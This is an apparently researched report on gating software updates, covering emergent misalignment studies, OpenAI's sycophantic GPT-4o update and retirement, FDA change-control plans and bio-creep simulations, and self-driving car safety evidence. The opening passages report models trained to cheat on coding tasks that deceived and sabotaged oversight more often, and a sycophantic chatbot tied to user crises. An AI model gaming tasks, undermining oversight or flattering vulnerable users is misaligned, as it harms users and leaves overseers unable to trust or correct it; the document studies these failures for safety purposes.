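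Narrow faults don't always spread this way. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, though it did deceive and sabotage oversight more often. They also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A small amount of training can therefore repair behaviour as well as damage it, so a developer can predict little about a change's effect from the amount of training.

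Later work has looked for the cause inside the models. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. Nadaf located a related structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained to produce, so a developer could not simply use it to make every update safe.

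Nadaf's results also weaken the original finding that framing insecure code as teaching material prevents misalignment. In this smaller model, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers without that framing and 4.5 to 8.0% with it. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate from zero to 40.7%.

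The kind of training data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal patterns to web documents about villains, domination and similar themes. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the content of these human-written documents reliably caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

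*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain all this as ordinary generalisation from training data instead of attributing human-like personas to models. Under either explanation, a release gate that tests only the subject of the training is not enough. Even a broad test can miss the problem if it uses too few questions, because misalignment varies a lot from one question to the next. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. A developer might use that to choose test questions.

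### How much the quick rollback helped

OpenAI believes its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use, and that it can limit the harm by fixing problems quickly. The April response supports this. OpenAI changed the model's instructions about two days after completing the rollout and removed the update about two days after that. In June 2025, it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. That time, automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a public outcry.

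But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even in a few days, a harm that affected one in 100,000 of them could have reached as many as 5,000 people. Faults are also easier to detect quickly when users can see them and complain. Somebody who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot may see nothing to complain about, and the damage may take weeks to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

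The rollback also left some sycophancy in place, because GG, the late-March version OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked its gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases extended beyond the few days when HH was the default. The reporting does not establish how many resulted from sycophancy, but the cases suggest that the greater danger came from versions that stayed in use for months. A gate that compared each new version with GG would have accepted any candidate no more sycophantic than GG.

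Small changes may also fail to remove the fault. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought targeted fixes might help a little, but that fully curing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. The easy repair in Wang and colleagues' experiment is only weak evidence against this, because it removed a fault that the researchers had just introduced, whereas sycophancy arises partly from the human preferences that developers use throughout training.

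### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI made a much larger change on 7 August 2025, when it began replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users lost the old model as soon as their account received the new one, with no notice period. OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing choice between models by having the system choose for them. Many users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

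The next day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 10 August, according to Gizmodo, users could turn it on in their settings, and on 12 August Altman announced that it was back in the menu for all paid users. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

OpenAI had evidence about the alternative to GPT-4o, whereas in the formal lock-in argument such evidence is lacking. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and in October a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still failed to notice harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users found the safer behaviour cold and wanted the old model, partly for the warmth that had worried its critics. According to VentureBeat, one critic argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself a symptom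 of the model's skill at pleasing people.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August that used the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The way OpenAI removed the model also seems to have mattered. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many users agreed with them.

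This evidence partly supports gradual change, because notice and a period of overlap might have prevented some of the anger. It also supports the lock-in objection. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers how emotional attachment could keep a system in service longer than is technically optimal. A release gate based on user preference would make this worse, because people used to flattery may rate a more honest replacement lower.

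OpenAI found partial ways around the problem. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that in September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. People could keep the old model for most purposes while a newer one handled the riskiest exchanges. OpenAI also made its newer models more like the old one. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from GPT-4o users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it could retire GPT-4o because of those improvements and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

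OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, 641 days after the model's launch. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* describes renewed protests and cancellations, which came as OpenAI faced lawsuits over deaths linked to the model. Business and education customers kept access to it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

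Software developers could use GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' programs to its models. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report from October, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the earliest API version. It also reported that the campaign was still active and that one supporter had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two general-purpose API versions on 14 January 2027.

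Because users were attached to GPT-4o, OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for about six months longer, but only for paying users who chose to keep using it. For everyone else, OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025 in a single large change.

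## Medical software updates and gradual decline

Whether a release gate can prevent gradual decline depends partly on which earlier version each update has to match. OpenAI could choose that version itself. For AI medical devices sold in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides when a changed device needs a new review. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

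Most of them reached the market through 510(k), a procedure for moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through a separate procedure, De Novo, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

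Substantial equivalence resembles the strict release rule because both judge a new system against one already in use. But under substantial equivalence, the existing system, called the predicate, may be another company's product, and the evidence comes from performance tests, which don't require the predicate's logs.

The FDA designed this system for products that change little after sale. A maker generally has to file a new submission if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a program on new scans can therefore require a new submission, even when it is meant to make the program more accurate. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after sale, notes that makers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation.

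### Changes agreed in advance

In 2019 FDA proposed a way for makers to release some updates without returning for review each time, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can release any change that follows the plan. The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which reissued FDA's December 2024 guidance. A plan has three parts:

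- **Description of the changes.** Each change must be specific enough to test, and FDA recommends listing only a limited number. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Protocol for making them.** This covers data collection, retraining, performance tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the release itself, including how the maker will inform users and monitor results.
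- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then describes how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

A plan might cover retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The device must keep its intended use. A plan therefore favours changes that the maker can foresee, whatever their size. Any other change still needs FDA review if it could significantly affect safety.

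FDA recommends testing each updated version against both the original device and the version it replaces. If an update does not meet its pass marks, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The guidance is advisory, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be selling a misbranded device, which FDA can seize.

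These tests usually measure sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the device correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under a plan. The new version had to reach the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. The maker also compared the two versions within separate groups of patients to confirm that the new one was not appreciably worse for any group.

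Few AI devices have a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies may have identified plans differently. Dabek and colleagues thought even inexperienced makers could use the process, and could not say why other makers had not.

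Some companies would prefer less review. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review and reaffirmed change plans as its preferred way to handle updates.

### Whether old flaws carry forward

Comparing a new device with its predicate could preserve the predicate's flaws. If the predicate often misses a disease in one group of patients, the new device can match its overall accuracy and miss the same patients. Small losses could also add up along a chain of devices if each is slightly worse than its predicate but close enough to count as equivalent.

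The law limits the second danger for changes made under a plan. The U.S. Code allows a company to use as a predicate only the version that FDA cleared or approved before those changes, so an update that made a device slightly worse can't immediately lower the standard for the next company. But once FDA has cleared the updated device in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate too. The restriction also has a drawback, because until that clearance a newcomer has to match only the original version, even if the maker has since greatly improved it.

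The concern about gradual decline rests mainly on theory and simulation, because public records give little evidence of how often AI devices inherit flaws. Of the 168 devices in the 2024 study, only 73 had public summaries that reported patients' sex, and only 26 had ones that reported race or ethnicity. Outsiders usually can't tell from these summaries whether a new device shares its predicate's weakness in a particular group. Slow decline is also hard to detect after sale. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it because it doesn't count as a reportable event.

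### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what could happen if the FDA let makers update their software automatically. The FDA's 2019 proposal had not specified how a plan should determine which updates to approve. In their simulations, a maker proposes a new version at regular intervals, results from new patients accumulate, and a fixed rule determines whether that version is approved.

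Feng and colleagues borrowed the problem from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Bio-creep is the gradual decline that can occur when each drug that passes becomes the comparison for the next. They considered it a greater danger for software, because a company can change a program far more easily than a drug.

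Under their rule, an update is acceptable if it is no more than 5 percentage points worse than the comparison version on every measure and better on at least one. In the test, an update counts as unacceptable until the maker provides data showing that it meets both conditions.

A margin permits useful trades, such as a much higher sensitivity in return for a slightly lower specificity. It also reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose two versions each detect 80% of cases and the maker tests them on separate groups of patients. The maker would need about 800 people with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version is at most 5 points worse. A 1-point margin would require about 20,000 per group. With no margin, an update exactly as good as the old version would pass only about one time in 20.

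But the rule doesn't require the gain on one measure to be as large as the loss on the other. In the simulation designed to produce bio-creep, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Starting from 80% on both, the versions would go as follows, ignoring errors in the tests:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the version before | Against the original |
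|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | passes | passes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | passes | fails |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | passes | fails |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | passes | fails |

After two updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower than the original's, and after eight they are 5 points lower. Every version passes when compared with the one before it, but version 2 already fails when compared with the original, because it doesn't improve on it in either measure.

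If each version is at least as good as the one before it on every measure, the latest is at least as good as the first. This no longer holds if an update may be worse on some measure. A release gate with no margin for loss would therefore permit decline only through errors in its tests, but it would also reject many updates whose gains outweigh their losses, and it would require far more data.

A maker could propose such updates with good intentions. It might simplify a program, use fewer or cheaper measurements, or repeatedly fit new versions too closely to its training data. It might also have worse motives. Feng and colleagues note that companies have changed medical products to extend patents, make comparison harder for competitors, or sell something as new and improved. The researchers therefore let the simulated maker propose anything, including versions designed to exploit the rule.

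### Comparing the approval rules

Feng and colleagues compared six rules and ran each simulation 50 times. The two simplest rules were to never update and to approve every update. Two others tested each candidate at a 5% error rate, one against the original version and the other against the last approved version. The two strictest required each candidate to be acceptable compared with every approved version and limited how many mistaken approvals could accumulate.

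The table shows sensitivity under each rule. The first two columns show the final version's performance, and the last two show the average over the whole run, which also reflects how long patients waited for improvements. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Approval rule | Steady decline, final | Improvement, then ups and downs, final | Retraining on growing data, average | Large improvements, average |
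|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | useless | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Test against all approved versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Test against all approved versions, growing error budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

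In the steady-decline simulation, the rule that tested updates against the last approved version approved about nine of them over 200 rounds, and sensitivity and specificity fell from about 79% to 72%. The two rules that tested against all approved versions approved about one update and kept both measures near 78%. This agrees with the worked example, in which the first trade is acceptable and the second is not.

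Testing against the original worked equally well there, but it failed in the second simulation. The first version was poor, at about 70%, and the proposals improved for 15 rounds before alternating between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software had improved, a candidate much worse than the current version could still beat the original. Testing against the original approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, and the software finished at 75%. It finished at 80% when candidates were tested against the last approved version or against all approved versions.

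FDA advises makers to compare an update with both the original and the last modified version. Comparing with the original limits how far the software can fall below its starting point, but it protects later gains less. Suppose that a device improves from 70% to 80% on both measures, and its maker then proposes the same unfavourable trades. With a 5-point margin, about 15 further updates could each pass both comparisons and together lose nearly all of the gain. Testing against all approved versions would stop the decline much earlier. FDA lets makers set the pass marks in each plan. In an appendix to its guidance, it asks how they will compare an update with previously validated versions, so a maker could choose the stricter test.

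In three of the four simulations, however, testing only against the last approved version worked as well as the stricter rules or slightly better. It failed only when every proposed update made the device slightly worse, which Feng and colleagues consider less realistic than a mixture of good and bad updates. Their study shows that a series of approved updates can make a device worse, but not how often this happens.

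### What the strict rules cost

The same simulations show what patients lose when a maker never updates its program. In the second simulation, a locked program continued to detect 70% of people with the disease, while careful updating reached 80%. The locked program would miss about 100 more of every 1,000 people with the disease. This supports the objection that strict release rules can lock in a flawed system, although every updating rule except the one that approved everything at least partly avoided the problem.

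Strict testing also delayed improvements. In the third simulation, the maker kept retraining a simple model on more data. Average sensitivity was 92% when every update was approved and 82.5% under the strictest rules. But all the updating rules finished at about 95%, because the maker kept improving its candidates while it waited, until one was so much better than the approved version that even a strict test could easily confirm the difference.

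The fourth simulation removed this chance to catch up. Each candidate was 4 points better on both measures than the version already approved, so a delayed approval also delayed every later improvement. With a fixed error budget, the strict rule approved about three updates in 20 rounds and averaged 75.3%, against 79% when the maker released everything. The strict rule would miss about 37 more of every 1,000 people with the disease over that period. Feng and colleagues write that some final models differed by 4%, but in their results every updating rule finished near 80%, so the loss came from delayed approvals.

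How much a strict gate delays progress therefore depends on whether developers can keep improving a system before they release it. A company that trains on stored scans can, but one that needs data from the new version in use is closer to the fourth simulation, so each delay sets it back further. Releasing everything looks best in both cases only because Feng and colleagues designed the candidates to improve. In the steady-decline simulation, the same policy eventually produced a program with no diagnostic value.

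### A budget for mistakes

Mistaken approvals can accumulate over repeated tests, as they can in Daedalus. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the strict rules an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals over a recent period. They counted an approval as bad if the update was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

The fixed budget capped the expected number of errors at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Split equally among 15 candidates, the budget allows an error rate of about 1.3% for each, compared with 5% under the simpler rules. This is one reason the strict rules were slower.

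Comparing each candidate with many earlier versions doesn't use up more of the budget. The rule makes the comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass every comparison, including the first one it should fail, and that one stops it with the intended probability. The tests use only data collected after the maker proposes the candidate, so the maker can't tune the candidate to the test data.

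The budget can't give both permanent protection and quick approvals. If a maker proposes one version a month, a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 months allows up to 1.6 over ten years. To keep the ten-year total at 0.2, the maker would have to cut the error rate for each test to about 0.17%, and good updates would take much longer to approve because each would need more data. Over an unlimited period, each new test's share of the budget shrinks towards zero until almost nothing can pass.

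The second strict rule increases the maker's error budget each time a version proves superior to the previous benchmark and becomes the new one. Feng and colleagues tied the increase to new benchmarks rather than ordinary approvals because a maker could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. The extra budget made little difference in the simulations. It raised average sensitivity by 0.4 points when improvements were large but did not raise it when they were slow, because the maker then seldom found a new benchmark.

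Feng and colleagues suggest that the answer may be to stop relying on a fully automatic rule. Experts could analyse the software comprehensively every couple of years, and the maker could use an automatic gate for quick updates in between. An expert might notice a trend that no single test had revealed, and could examine things the chosen measures don't cover.

FDA's current system allows something similar when a maker applies for a change outside its plan. The maker should then summarise the updates it has released, so that FDA understands how the device now performs. But if those updates followed the plan, FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The maker also applies only when it wants to make such a change, so the application may come long after a decline has begun, or never.

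### When patients and hospitals change

The main simulations assume that the software is always used on the same kinds of patients. This favours the locked version, which in practice can become less accurate as treatments and patient populations change. It also favours the error budgets, because past results then remain a good guide to future ones.

Feng and colleagues tested the second assumption with candidates that were worse than the approved version on average. When conditions changed but each candidate stayed worse, the fixed-budget rule still rejected nearly all of them. When the candidates were sometimes temporarily better, the rule made mistakes, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the software had never been updated. A maker would therefore need to check that its versions keep roughly the same ranking over time before relying on this kind of rule.

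*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving software updates when conditions change. The method combines many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also average several versions of the software, with different weights, or make no prediction and leave the case to someone else. Making no prediction carries a fixed penalty, chosen in advance to reflect how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

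If conditions change gradually enough, the method keeps the average loss below the penalty for declining to answer plus a small margin. In simulations and tests on real data, it learned to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable and to decline more often when performance kept dropping. But its guarantee is weaker than that of the strict release rule, because it compares the software's loss with the penalty for declining. If that penalty is high, a new version could be worse than its predecessor and still meet the limit.

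The method also needs correct diagnoses for a sample of patients in every period, and these can be hard to obtain. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for early cancer. Confirming a diagnosis may take up to 30 months, and the test result may itself change what doctors and patients do. Once the diagnoses are known, a maker can run the same scans through any version of a program that reads them. This doesn't work for software that recommends treatment, and both studies leave out that kind of software.

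Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes updates harder to define. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a generative AI device may change through its underlying model, its instructions or the way it looks up information. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. In August FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate them. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would let patients use these devices sooner but with less evidence that they are safe.

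## Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting for proof

Releasing a system before anyone has proved it safe can save lives if the system it replaces is dangerous enough. Human driving may be that dangerous. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so each year spent gathering evidence about a safer alternative could lead to many avoidable deaths. RAND, a US research organisation, published two influential studies of this problem when self-driving cars were still mostly test vehicles. One calculated how far a car would have to drive to prove itself safe, and the other calculated how many people might die during the wait.

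### How many miles a proof takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013 US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car causes F deaths per mile, the probability that it covers n miles without a death is

(1 − F)^n

To show with 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers, its developer needs so many miles without a death that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of doing as well. Setting F to 0.0000000109 and the probability to 0.05 gives

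n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the largest cited in the study, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even a car 80% safer than human drivers would have about a 45% chance of causing at least one death in its first 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for two more demanding tests, and for harms that are more common than deaths:

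| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

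The required distance grows quickly as the car's death rate gets closer to that of human drivers. Showing that a car only 5% safer causes fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. This is a serious problem for the strict release rule, because successive versions usually differ much less than a good self-driving car differs from the average human driver.

Each substantial software change also reopens the question of whether the car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists software updates first among the limits of the RAND calculation, because each update, perhaps as often as once a week, may invalidate earlier experience. A fleet that took 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles would finish with very different software from what it started with. Much of the old evidence may still apply after a small fix, but the mileage formula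 can't show how much, because a single altered rule may change what the car does in the situations that lead to fatal crashes.

### How many lives the wait might cost

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model estimates deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies the main inputs, such as how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, whether cheap travel leads to more driving, and whether older cars can receive upgrades. Kalra and Groves stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model predicts none of these.

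They ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, though in some the difference was small. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | by 2035 | from the start |
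| 80% of all miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths than early release, mainly because it delays the point at which self-driving cars are both much safer and widely used. Hardly any of the difference comes from the cars being 10% safer at release. With 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and cover a tenth of all miles save about 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover four-fifths of all miles save about 26,600.

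The result therefore depends on the assumption that cars improve much faster once the public uses them. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) compares self-driving cars to teenage drivers, who need practice on real roads to become good drivers but endanger others while they practice. If developers could make cars nearly perfect by 2035 using simulators and small fleets, and people then adopted them quickly, waiting would do far less harm. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that cars would improve so rapidly without widespread use.

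The two studies are also hard to combine. A regulator who wants to admit cars that are 10% safer has to be able to identify them. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. In testimony to Congress, Kalra suggested releasing a small number of cars first and raising the limit once they had proved safe in use. At the time, US rules let a maker sell up to 2,500 cars a year under a safety exemption. If that many cars drove as constantly as the imagined test fleet, they would cover 275 million miles in about six months, but the public would share the road with them before the proof was complete.

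Other criticisms concern what the model leaves out. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already warned that an early crash might provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) objects to counting only total deaths, because the public might reject a technology that saved people in cars but killed more cyclists. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor Nuro had influenced the study.

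### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven enough miles to test some of these ideas. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The table shows roughly how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

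| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The expected figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight given to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the expected injury figure because it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The choice of city matters more, since the expected injury rate in San Francisco is over three times the rate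 in Phoenix. But Waymo's highest injury crash rate in the five areas, 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles, is less than half the lowest expected human rate, 1.95 in Phoenix.

There are still good reasons for caution. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from having new vehicles. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and it doesn't cover freeways or roads with much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and classes the severity as unknown when it can't obtain the report in time. Waymo's own researchers did most of the analysis, though they used crash reports that the law requires, published the data and put the methods through peer review. The Insurance Institute for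 Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles and reported its conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged car. Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries, and the miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, criticises the industry for claiming success before it has enough data on deaths.

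Even for injuries, showing that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is much easier than showing that a new version is no worse than the last. At the published rates, about 2 million miles would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars injure people less often than human drivers. Showing that a new version's injury rate is no more than 20% above its predecessor's would take about 230 million miles if the two were equally safe. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so each check would have taken more than a year. Waymo would probably have detected a doubling of the injury rate within about a month.

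Waymo's results also suggest that large safety gains before widespread use were more plausible than Kalra and Groves assumed in *The Enemy of Good*, at least in cities that a company has mapped. Waymo's cars achieved an 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand vehicles and a total distance of less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But the gains came slowly after Google started testing in 2009 and depended partly on driving on public roads, and people elsewhere still do not have them.

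### How Waymo releases new software

Waymo can't rely on crash counts to approve each release, so it uses them to check its decisions afterwards. Before a release, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Part of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo (2023) cites reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance alongside its data from the road. The collision tests compare the system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

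Waymo also replays recorded drives with new software. Developers have long used the same idea to work out what a car would have done if its human test driver hadn't taken control. Replay lets a team test a new version on a rare situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. But as with recorded conversations, the record doesn't show how others would have reacted to different behavior. If the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the developer has to simulate how the driver behind would react.

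Waymo says it introduces driverless service to a new city in stages, starting with its own employees. In Houston and Dallas, it opened the service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after carrying more than 100,000 riders in one city and nearly 150,000 in the other. It planned to add freeways in Dallas after more driverless testing. The driving system may change little between cities, but driving conditions differ, so good results in Phoenix are only partial evidence of how it will perform in Houston.

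### Faults that crash counts missed

Waymo's checks have missed several faults that barely show in its crash record. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, so a car that had correctly stopped might treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

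The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. The strict release rule should catch this kind of change, but only if the records include enough encounters with stopped school buses and someone counts illegal passing as a failure. Waymo had no reports of collisions from these events, so a gate based on injuries would have passed the update.

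The repair was also hard to verify. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, and its safety chief said they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

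Other recalls also involved rare situations and few injuries. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the software might slow for deep water but not stop. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day and recalled 3,791 vehicles. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May.

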